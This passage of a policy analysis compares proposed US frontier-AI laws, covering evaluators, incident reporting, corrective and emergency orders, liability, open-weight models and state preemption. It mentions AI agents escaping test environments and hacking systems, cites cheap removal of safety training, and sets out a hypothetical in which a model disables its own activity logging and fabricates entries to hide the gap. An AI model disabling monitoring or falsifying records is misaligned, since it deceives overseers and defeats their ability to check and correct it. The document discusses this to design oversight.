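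Civil penalties and court orders would enforce a corrective order. For the largest developers, the court order is probably the more important of the two. The July bill's ordinary maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. If the same figure applied here, Cedar would owe up to $90 million for ignoring a corrective order for 90 days. Cedar takes in about $18 million a day, so it could pay that and keep ignoring the order. But a company that disobeys a court order is in contempt, and the judge can keep raising the fines until it complies.

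The emergency order in the July bill is for imminent catastrophic risks. It suspends or restricts the model for 45 days at first, then for renewable periods of 90. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the department used the power, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such limits make sense for an order that can shut down a company's main product before a judge has looked at the evidence. A corrective order, by contrast, is meant to get a problem fixed, so it naturally ends when the developer has fixed it, however long that takes. The model can usually stay in use meanwhile, so a mistaken order would harm the developer less. There is normally time for a hearing before the order takes effect.

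Corrective and emergency orders could overlap, though. A corrective order that bars a model's release until its developer has fixed a fault would in effect suspend the model, and it could last much longer than 45 days. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. If a corrective order can also keep a model off the market, an official who lacks the evidence for an emergency order, or who dislikes its deadlines, might use a corrective order instead. The revised bill could prevent this by barring corrective orders from suspending a model, or by applying the emergency procedures to any that do.

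Some supporters of the July bill would object to letting the Commerce Department order repairs at all. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised the bill for having the department set licensing criteria for evaluators and "intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk." On this view, the specialists are in the private sector, and a department that can order any repair will end up making engineering decisions it doesn't understand. That worry is reasonable, but requiring evaluators to recommend the corrections partly answers it, because officials would mostly be deciding whether to enforce a specialist's advice. A drawback of the July bill is that if officials can't act until a danger is imminent, they are left with only their most drastic power.

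### Who chooses the evaluator

Once an evaluator's recommendation can become a legal obligation, a developer has much more reason to want a lenient evaluator. Under the July bill, a very large developer would hire its own IVO and could presumably switch to another later. The sponsors knew of this risk, and their bill would prohibit material misrepresentations in evaluators' reports. It would also have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, but this reporting would not by itself make them more independent.

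Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the July bill "a meaningful step forward" but thought it lacked "truly independent verification". He also wanted companies to keep records made at the time of a decision. The revision addresses independence by having the government assign the evaluators. It would also guarantee them access, which the July bill had largely done already. Neither change would help if a company had not recorded why it released a model.

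The best evidence on assigned auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Working with the regulator, the economists randomly assigned each factory to keep this system or move to a new one.

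Under the new system, the regulator's side assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more. The economists also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys.

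Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some of the same auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the system was more at fault than the auditors.

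This is strong evidence that auditors shade their findings when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It is weaker evidence for assignment alone, because the trial combined assignment with the central fund and repeat measurements, either of which could have produced most of the effect. If a federal official assigned Cedar's evaluator but Cedar negotiated the fee, or if nobody checked the evaluator's results, the bill would copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

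A study of bond ratings helps isolate the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, and its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. This wasn't a randomized trial, and something else may have changed in 1974. But the result is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, and it suggests that the bill should settle who pays as well as who chooses.

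IVOs would have much the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat, but losing a client could hurt them more. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find others. Under the July bill, only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO, and an IVO that annoyed one of them could lose a large part of its income. Assigning IVOs to companies would remove that threat.

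The main difference is that only parts of an AI evaluation can be checked by repeating them. An auditor in Gujarat reported a number, and an engineer with the same equipment could check it. A second team can likewise rerun a test of whether a model's safeguards block requests for help with a weapon, or check whether one employee can copy the weights. But nobody can measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators might disagree about that by a factor of ten, and the disaster that would prove one of them wrong may never happen. I therefore expect assignment to improve the factual parts of a report a good deal and the overall verdict much less.

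Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. If only three firms can competently test a frontier model, and one is far better than the others at cybersecurity, random assignment could give a developer the wrong firm. The July bill would let an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining fully responsible for it. That would help, as long as the developer doesn't choose the subcontractors.

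Assigning evaluators carries its own risk, because they would have to please whoever assigns them. An official could send a lenient firm to a favored company and a hostile one to a company that had criticized the president. Developers have some reason to worry about this, since the administration forced Fable 5 off the market in June. The Gujarat trial addressed the problem by assigning auditors at random. A federal program could do the same among the firms qualified for each job and rotate them every few years.

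Congress tried a similar approach with rating agencies after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning the agencies to certain complex securities, and then to set one up unless it found a better alternative. The commission did the study but never set up the system. If a bill merely authorized the assignment of AI evaluators, or left the method to later rules, that system could easily go unbuilt too.

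### What companies would have to report

The revision would widen incident reporting by requiring developers to report near misses, cases of a model deceiving them, and incidents they should have known about.

Near misses matter because catastrophes are rare, and a regulator that counts only catastrophes will have almost nothing to learn from until it is too late. The revision would recover some of the information that the sponsors gave up in July, when they dropped the June draft's duty to report failed safeguards. Incidents like the OpenAI hack had increased the demand for that information. Kelley reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam was seeking new language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Other developers would want to know how an agent got through two of three barriers before someone noticed, even if it did not escape.

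Near misses are hard to define. Models in testing constantly try forbidden things, and a duty to report each attempt would overwhelm the regulator. A company that expects a report to lead to a corrective order will also tend to read the definition narrowly. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential, voluntary accounts of close calls since the 1970s, and the people who report are largely protected from penalties for unintentional mistakes. Mandatory reporting to a regulator would lose some of the candor of a voluntary system, but it would cover companies that would otherwise not report.

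The July bill already covered deception, but only outside designed tests and only if it materially raised catastrophic risk. The second condition leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, since a company can nearly always say that a particular lie was harmless. How much the revision adds on deception depends on which of these conditions it drops. Dropping the exception for designed tests would probably be a mistake, because developers run those tests to find deception and might run fewer if they had to report every instance they found to the government.

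The duty to report what a developer should have known about closes a more basic gap. A company with poor monitoring may never form the reasonable belief that starts the July bill's 72-hour period, so it can have a cleaner record than a careful company that files reports. A "should have known" rule removes that advantage. If competent monitoring would have caught agents attacking another company's computers, the developer can't excuse its failure to report by saying that nobody looked at the logs.

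Courts routinely apply this test to employers and manufacturers by asking what a competent company would have noticed. The objection that it punishes companies in hindsight, when every warning sign looks obvious, has some merit, particularly for a technology in which normal practice changes every few months. The federal minimum requirements for safety frameworks could reduce the uncertainty by specifying what monitoring a developer needs.

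### The Office of AI Security

This would be a lot of work for a regulator that the July bill set up in a single line, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Three sets of rules would already be due within 180 days. Under the revision, the regulator would also have to assign evaluators, handle more incident reports and prepare corrective orders.

It would also create an Office of AI Security to do the work, under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. This official would rank below the under secretary in the July bill but would probably have a stronger position. The under secretary would owe the job entirely to the Commerce Secretary. Under the revision, senators could publicly question a nominee about plans for using the new powers, and could reject someone who didn't intend to use them. Confirmation takes only a simple majority, which the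 incoming Democrats will have.

Senate confirmation also has drawbacks. The post could stay vacant for months if the president and the Senate disagreed, and an acting official may be reluctant to order a large company to do anything. Confirmation lets senators reject an unsuitable nominee, but it doesn't let them make the administration enforce the law. The official also wouldn't be independent, because the president could still dismiss an assistant secretary who displeased him.

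The office will need staff and funding, which the July bill did not authorize. A corrective order has to survive a challenge from a company with excellent lawyers and engineers who know the model far better than anyone in government, so an office with a dozen staff would issue very few orders.

### State law and the July sponsors

The revision would replace the July bill's ban on new state duties with a federal minimum that states could exceed. This addresses an objection ARI had pressed since the June draft, and goes further than some supporters had asked. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the July bill because its narrower preemption left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states.

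The floor is also the change most likely to lose Trahan her Republican partners. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the July bill, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, also praised its uniform standards in a statement that Obernolte's office published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. What the five other sponsors said in July therefore doesn't show whether they support the revision. The revision keeps and adds to the duties Obernolte had accepted, but removes the preemption he got in return.

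Trahan may have decided she no longer needed the trade. Democrats were about to control the House, and a bill that united them could pass there in 2027 without Obernolte. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws.

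## The SAFE AI Act outline of 19 November 2026

Unlike Trahan's revised bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She published the outline with two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia.

None of the three sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the July bill, so they will need other members to advance their bill. Beyer said they were drafting it "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". Maloy's seat on the Appropriations Committee could help later, because the bill would need a lot of money to work. Beyer began a graduate program in machine learning in his seventies and has worked on AI bills for several years. In March 2026 he and Jacobs introduced a much milder bill with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would require companies to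 disclose how they build, train and deploy foundation models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

Eight months later, Jacobs and Beyer wanted the government to be able to stop a model. The summer's incidents probably explain much of the change. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

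### What the sponsors announced

In its announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from "frontier labs", but does not specify how large a developer or model must be for the law to apply. If the bill used only the July bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would cover Alder, the invented company with $40 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending. If it also required substantial revenue, a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could avoid most of the duties.

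The announcement also does not specify what a safety framework must contain. Jacobs's criticism of self-policing implies that companies should not set the standard themselves, and Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system is widely used. She also promised "an outside set of eyes to check their work", which could mean private auditors or government staff.

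The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify who would receive the reports. Jacobs's examples are a useful test of any definition the sponsors choose. A bill that borrowed California's injury requirement would not cover the kind of hack she complained about.

The sponsors also promised civil penalties but gave no amounts. A fixed sum that would ruin Alder might hardly matter to Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue over three years. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by capping fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Cedar, the maximum would be about $200 million.

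The announcement is clearest on state law. States could adopt stronger protections, and Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. She has a local reason to care, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center had listed Utah among the states where the December 2025 executive order helped roll back or narrow AI legislation.

### The discussion draft

The text of this proposal appeared on 2 December as a discussion draft. Beyer's release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it the SAFE AI Act and names the same three sponsors. The draft has still not been introduced as a bill, so the sponsors can keep revising it into the new Congress without losing a place in any committee's queue.

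Hashim and colleagues judged the draft the strongest of the frontier AI bills then under consideration. They say it goes well beyond the November announcement.

| | Announcement, 19 November | Discussion draft, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | "An outside set of eyes" | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Timing of checks | Before "wide use" | Before internal use as well as before release |
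| Safety standards | Safety frameworks and "clear rules" | Models must meet standards that the government sets |
| Stopping a model | Emergency authority | Emergency orders, and a power to block release |
| Harm to third parties | Not mentioned | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions |
| Pace of development | Not mentioned | CAISI may limit growth in capabilities or in inputs |
| Start date | Not mentioned | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

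Under the draft, a company could not use a new model in its own research until evaluators had tested it. The draft doesn't plainly contradict anything in the announcement, but this requirement might surprise someone who had read only Maloy's statement, since a check before wide use sounds like an inspection shortly before a product launch.

That earlier check is probably the most important improvement on bills that start oversight at release, because a model can do a lot of damage before any customer uses it. It would not fully cover the OpenAI hack, because the agents escaped during testing. Evaluators working inside the company could help, though, by examining the test environment beforehand and asking what happens if the model gets out.

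### Evaluators inside the companies

The federal government already keeps staff inside some dangerous businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. They can walk into the control room unannounced, and they learn how the plant normally runs, so they can tell when something is odd. An AI evaluator with the same kind of access could watch a model over months, whereas a visiting tester sees only the version and documents the company has prepared for the visit.

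The usual worry is that resident inspectors come to see things the company's way, and bank supervision provides some evidence for it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of large banks, where it had examiners on site. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to press their concerns. The review rested largely on interviews, so it can't show how much of this came from working on site and how much from the New York Fed's culture. The nuclear regulator limits its inspectors to seven years at one plant, and an AI law could set a much shorter limit.

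Hiring would be at least as hard. An evaluator has to understand a frontier model well enough to find what its makers missed, and the companies pay such people far more than the government does. In June, CAISI's funding was $15 million a year. At $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 50 people, or ten at each of five companies, with nothing left for computers or headquarters staff. The draft's central idea therefore depends on an appropriation many times larger than CAISI's current one.

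The evaluators would also need standards to test against. Some are fairly easy to write. For example, the government could require that skilled testers get useful help with a nerve agent in no more than one of a thousand attempts. A standard for loss of control is much harder to write, since a model may behave well because it has recognized the test. Officials could require companies to monitor such a model closely whatever its results, but that would regulate the company's precautions rather than the model.

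### Emergency orders and blocked releases

Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and limited it to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If a company's AI agents were breaking into hospital networks, the danger would clearly meet both conditions. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is a serious danger even on the developer's secure servers, but an official would have trouble calling the danger immediate until somebody had stolen the weights or the company was about to release them.

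The announcement does not specify what stopping a model involves. An order could end only public access, or it could also halt the company's internal use and training. Only the broader order would do much about the incidents Jacobs cited, because those models were not yet public.

The sponsors also promised due process but did not say how long an order could last or when a developer could go before a judge. Those details matter to companies that saw the administration force Fable 5 off the market in June. A bill could let the government act as quickly as the July bill would while giving the developer an earlier court hearing.

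Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a release if a model seems "unacceptably dangerous", so the danger would not have to be immediate. That covers the pathogen example, where waiting for an emergency would be foolish. But "unacceptably" is a much looser word than "immediate", and the safety standards would have to define it. Otherwise a Secretary could block a model from a company the president disliked, or allow one from a company he favored, and it would be hard to prove either decision wrong.

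Hashim considered the delay the draft's biggest problem. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would start on 1 September 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders in the meantime but might have little to base them on. With no embedded evaluators and perhaps no mandatory federal incident reports, he would depend on voluntary testing, news stories and tips. The state laws would make up for some of this, because they would stay in force and developers would still have to report incidents to California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors could also start the federal reporting duty early, since a reporting system takes much less time to build than a corps of evaluators.

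### Limits on the pace of development

The draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The fear is that progress could become too fast for people to check each model before it helps build the next.

CAISI could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim reads this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The provision would not itself impose any of these limits, so its effect would depend on who ran CAISI.

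Inputs are easier to limit than capabilities because a regulator can count chips and computing operations before training starts. But a limit on computation slows only part of AI progress, since methods also improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose computation stayed constant would still make gains equivalent to multiplying its computation by 2.8 every year. Methods may improve even faster if AI systems are doing the research, which is the situation the limit is meant for.

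A limit on capabilities would target the right thing, but a company often can't tell how capable a model will be until it has trained it. So the rule would probably take effect after training. If a new model scored far above the last one, the company would have to stop and let the evaluators catch up before using it for further research. The choice of tests would matter a lot, since a model can get much better at research while its scores on older tests barely change.

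Republican leaders are likely to object that such limits would hand the lead to China, as Speaker Johnson said in September about a moratorium. A power to slow the fastest phase of automated research is much narrower than a moratorium, but it is the provision that most directly limits how quickly American companies can advance.

### Liability for what models do

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, is an example of such a third party. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim generally has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in the developer's own logs and there is no settled standard for careful testing.

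The draft's effect depends largely on whether a victim must still prove that the developer was careless. If the victim doesn't have to, the developer would pay whenever its model did the damage, much as a company that uses explosives pays when debris hits a neighbor's house. That would give developers a reason to take precautions no regulator has thought of. It may also lead them to keep useful agents off the market, because they would pay for every accident but receive only part of the benefit.

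"Unintended" also needs a careful definition. If a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's database, the user intends the break-in but the developer doesn't. If the word refers to the developer's intent, the developer would be liable for its customers' crimes. Using the user's intent instead would limit liability mainly to agents that went beyond their instructions, which fits the summer's incidents much better.

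### The objection about open-weight models

The power over releases and the liability rule both raise a problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. The objection is that developers would need federal permission to publish a model and would then be liable for versions that others had modified, so no sensible company would publish one.

The industry was already defending open release before the outline came out. In July, Masnick's *ai safety* described an open letter that Nvidia had organized against a possible attempt by the administration to ban or limit open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it some days after it appeared, but Anthropic did not. Although the letter wasn't a response to the SAFE AI Act, it shows that many companies would be ready to oppose a bill they thought would end open release.

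The objection about permission overstates what the draft does. Hashim and colleagues point out that the full licensing regime is in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would test the model against its standards and could block it. If officials do nothing, the model stays unpublished under licensing, whereas the developer can publish it under a power to block. But the developer has to wait until the tests are done, so the two systems are nearly the same unless the government has a deadline for testing.

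Even a fair regulator would probably be stricter with open models. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't get them back, even under an emergency order. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) showed that less than $200 was enough to undo the safety training of one of Meta's open models while keeping its general abilities. An evaluator would therefore have to judge an open model by what it could do without its safeguards, and a model that is acceptable on a company's servers might well fail.

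The draft could end open release of the most dangerous frontier models without restricting other open-weight models. Its sponsors describe it as a law for frontier AI, so it would not cover smaller models. How much that protects open developers depends on the threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed while computation got cheaper, more open models would cross it over time.

The liability half of the objection depends on whether a modified copy is still the developer's model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention modified versions in their description of the rule. Suppose Alder publishes a model, and a stranger removes the safeguards and runs it as an agent that steals a hospital's records. If Alder is liable, it has to pay for something it could neither see nor stop, and it would be hard to find an insurer for that risk. If Alder is not liable, a company can avoid responsibility for a dangerous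 model by giving it away, while a competitor that kept control of the same model would have to pay.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have distinguished between these cases. Someone who retrained a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the result would still have counted as a derivative of the original developer's model. That rule would do little to protect Alder, since removing safeguards costs a tiny fraction of $10 million. A fairer rule might require Alder to take reasonable care before publishing, including by testing what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Alder would then be liable for ignoring a foreseeable danger but not for everything that strangers later did.

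Foreign competition gives the critics a better argument. Congress can stop an American company from publishing a model, but it can't stop a Chinese company from posting weights online. If there were no American open models at the frontier, people who want to run their own would use Chinese ones, which no American evaluator had tested. That is a reason against blocking a model whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, though it doesn't justify publishing one that would help someone build a biological weapon.

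None of the three sponsors mentioned open-weight models when they announced the outline. The closest they came was Beyer's statement that they were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders" and wanted "constructive feedback". It is not clear that open-weight developers belong to either group, but they can still get the wording changed while the text is a discussion draft.

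## The two House plans compared, and the dispute over stricter state laws

Both House plans of 19 November, the Trahan revision and the SAFE AI Act, would let states keep stricter laws. The June draft's treatment of state laws was the main reason critics opposed it. The two plans differ over how federal officials would learn that a model is dangerous and what they could then do about it.

For the Trahan revision, the table lists the July bill's terms wherever her office announced no change, on the assumption that those terms still stand. The SAFE AI Act entries combine the November announcement with Hashim and colleagues' description of the December discussion draft.

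| | Trahan revision | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | "Frontier labs"; the announcement gives no threshold |
| Who sets the standard | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and evaluators judge whether precautions are adequate | The government sets standards that models must meet |
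| Evaluators | Private, licensed and assigned by the government | Government staff inside the companies |
| Incident reports | Required, including near misses and incidents the developer should have known about | Required; the announcement gives no definition or deadline |
| Power to order corrections | Corrective order | No separate order announced, but CAISI could require more human oversight |
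| Power to stop a model | Emergency order | Emergency order, and a power to block release |
| Penalties | Civil penalties and court orders | Civil penalties, amounts not announced, and liability to third parties |
| State law | Floor | Floor |
| Sponsors | One Democrat (the July bill had three members from each party) | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| State of the text | Section-by-section summary, with bill text to follow | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

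### Where the plans compete

The main choice is between private and public evaluators. Trahan would have the government license private firms and assign them to developers, so the program could start with a fairly small federal staff. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would use government specialists, whom Congress would need to pay for. If Congress passed their bill but appropriated little money, there would be few evaluators, and models might wait a long time for testing.

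Congress could also use both methods, starting with the SAFE AI Act's evaluators and moving to Trahan's later. This would follow the gradual handover that ARI proposes. ARI also wants officials to keep the power to act if the private firms fail.

The plans also differ on timing. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a new model internally. Trahan's evaluators would assess the largest companies continuously, but a company would not need their approval to start using a model. A developer that wanted to move quickly would probably prefer her plan, even though it has more ways to punish mistakes.

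Despite these differences, the sponsors have worked together. In September, Trahan and Beyer jointly pressed House leaders to act at once, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Congress could add Trahan's corrective order to a bill with government evaluators. But committee time is limited, and members who want to sponsor one major AI safety bill may have to choose between the two plans. Trahan sits on the main committee, while the other plan has a Republican sponsor.

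### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose Cedar, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue over three years, has a frontier model that writes code for the company's researchers. Separate software records every command the model runs. On day 1, an engineer notices a two-hour gap in the record. On day 3, she finds good evidence that the model switched the recording off. On day 10, Cedar confirms that the model did this and that it also added false entries to fill the gap. Nobody was testing the model for deception at the time, and nothing was stolen or damaged.

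| | Is a report due? | To whom and when? | Could an official order a fix? | Could an official stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, by day 25 | No | No |
| July bill | Probably | Commerce Department, by day 6 | No clear power | Only if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Trahan revision | Almost certainly | Commerce Department, by day 6 if the July deadline stands | Yes, if the fault counts as a failure to reduce risk | Only if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
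| SAFE AI Act | Unsettled | Unsettled | Possibly, through rules on human oversight | Only if the danger is serious and immediate, though officials could block a later release |

Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so Cedar would have to report this incident only as deception. Cedar must then decide whether a model that hid two hours of its work has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. An honest company could say no if the model had no access to anything dangerous. If Cedar says yes, it has 15 days from discovery to report the incident. In the table, the 15 days start with the confirmation on day 10, but under a strict reading they would start on day 3, making the report due on day 18. Either way, California can't order Cedar to change anything. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million if Cedar had broken its own framework,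 for example by promising continuous monitoring and not providing it.

The July bill sets the same condition for deception, but its category for loss of control doesn't require an injury. Cedar's model turned off its own monitoring and was arguably out of control for two hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so Cedar's lawyers could argue that none occurred because the model never left Cedar's computers. If a report is due, the 72-hour deadline runs from the reasonable belief on day 3.

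Cedar's evaluator might also find the gap and recommend a remedy, but Cedar could refuse. Erin Houchin, one of the July bill's Republican sponsors, said after an AI system escaped from testing that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Yet under the bill, the Freedom of Information Act would not cover the assessment reports that the regulator receives, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026). Journalists could not use the act to get the evaluator's full account of what happened at Cedar.

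Under the Trahan revision, Cedar would find it much harder to argue that it owes no report, because the incident is both a deception and a near miss. If Cedar had noticed the gap only on day 60, the "should have known" rule would let officials ask whether a competent company would have read its logs sooner. Officials could also issue a corrective order requiring Cedar to run the recording software on a computer that the model can't reach. Trahan's summary came without bill text, so it is unclear exactly which faults an order could cover.

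The SAFE AI Act might bring the incident to light fastest, because a government evaluator inside Cedar could see the gap on day 1. But the announcement doesn't specify whether Cedar itself must report the incident, or whether it must withdraw a model that passed a test before use and failed later. CAISI's power to require human oversight seems to fit this case well, though it is unclear whether CAISI could use it against one company at short notice.

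None of the four would likely stop the model on these facts. An official would need evidence of a much nearer danger, such as the model having used the two hours to copy its weights to an outside server. The practical difference is therefore in what happens short of a shutdown, and the Trahan revision is clearest about that.

Both House plans would also leave California's reporting duty in place, along with those of New York and Illinois from January 2027. If the incident met the states' definition, Cedar could have to file up to four reports on the same facts, though it might file fewer if the states accepted the federal report in place of their own. Supporters of a ceiling object to this duplication.

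### What different state rules cost

The first argument for a ceiling is compliance cost. Obernolte and Franklin wanted the July bill to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance, and Scott Peters, Ted Cruz and President Trump have made the same argument. Trahan used to agree, and in June she and Obernolte argued for "a clear national framework" in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

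None of them has published an estimate of what the three frontier laws cost together. The best-known estimate for a patchwork of state laws is about privacy. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that such laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of the frontier laws, because privacy laws affect a huge number of businesses, many of them small, while the frontier laws put most of their duties on a handful of very large ones. Out-of-state businesses would also still pay much of that amount to comply with a single national privacy law of similar strictness.

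The relevant cost is the extra amount a company pays because the rules differ. That amount should be small for the three existing laws, because one safety framework written to New York's standard would largely satisfy all three. Illinois's yearly audit is the largest additional duty.

If the differences required 20 more lawyers and engineers at $500,000 each, which is a generous assumption, they would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1 percent of what Cedar spends on AI. For Birch, the invented company with $3 billion in revenue over three years, that would be 1 percent of annual revenue. Alder, with $40 million in revenue over the same period, is too small for most of the states' duties to apply.

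The cost would grow, though, if all fifty states required their own audits. At $5 million each, the audits would total $250 million a year, which is 2.5 percent of Cedar's AI spending but a quarter of Birch's revenue. The cost argument is therefore weak against existing laws but would be much stronger if states stopped copying each other. The largest companies have the least reason to make this argument, since they could absorb the cost more easily than a rival like Birch.

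### Conflicting duties

The three frontier laws don't appear to conflict, although complying with differing rules can be expensive. Two rules conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and a company that reports within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. CSIS finds that states differ on key definitions and on scope, but a developer can usually comply by following the broadest definition.

A conflict between a state rule and a federal one is easier to resolve, because the federal rule wins even under a floor. If federal officials ordered Cedar to keep a security flaw secret until it was fixed, and a state law required Cedar to publish the flaw immediately, Cedar would follow the federal order. A conflict between two states is harder. If one state required developers to keep every record of a model's activity for five years and another required them to delete users' conversations after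 30 days, a company might have to build separate systems or stop offering the model in one of the states. Congress could resolve such a conflict when it arose, or let a federal agency do so, without barring stricter state rules in general.

### China and national expertise

Speaker Johnson and Cruz both worry that regulation will make the United States lose its lead over China. By that standard, a state law matters if it slows development. Publishing a framework or reporting a break-in takes staff time but doesn't delay a model, while a required 45 days of testing before release would. If federal law set only a floor, a state could impose that requirement on a model that the whole country uses. If several states did so, a company could normally run the tests at the same time, so the delay would be closer to the longest test than to their sum.

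But federal rules can slow development just as much. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would probably delay American companies more than anything in the three state laws. The argument about China is therefore mostly about strictness, and anyone who accepts it has as much reason to oppose a strict federal law as a strict state one. Houchin, who favored preemption, rejected the usual trade-off between innovation and guardrails, saying that both were necessary to stay ahead of America's adversaries.

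National expertise is a better argument. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may require classified information, which state officials generally don't have. States would also have to compete with the federal government, and with each other, for the few people who can test a frontier model. This is a good reason to leave testing and emergency decisions to the federal government, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from protecting whistleblowers or requiring a company to publish its safety plan, since neither requires classified information or people who can test models.

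Emergency shutdowns are the most plausible subject for a narrow ceiling. Federal officials might want to keep a model online briefly to trace criminals using it, while a state judge wants it shut off immediately. Anthropic's draft would have prevented this conflict by barring states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But the ban would also apply if federal officials had no plan and didn't want to act.

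### The case for letting states go further

Supporters of a floor point out that the states acted while Congress did nothing. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, 2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft would override the states and rely on federal oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist", quoted in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*.

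Acting first doesn't make the states right, and Congress regularly replaces early state laws with national ones. Branch's complaint is about timing, and it applies to the July bill too. Congress could fix the timing without a permanent floor by delaying each part of the ban until the matching federal duty took effect. Steinhauser's objection would still apply if the federal duties were weaker than the state ones.

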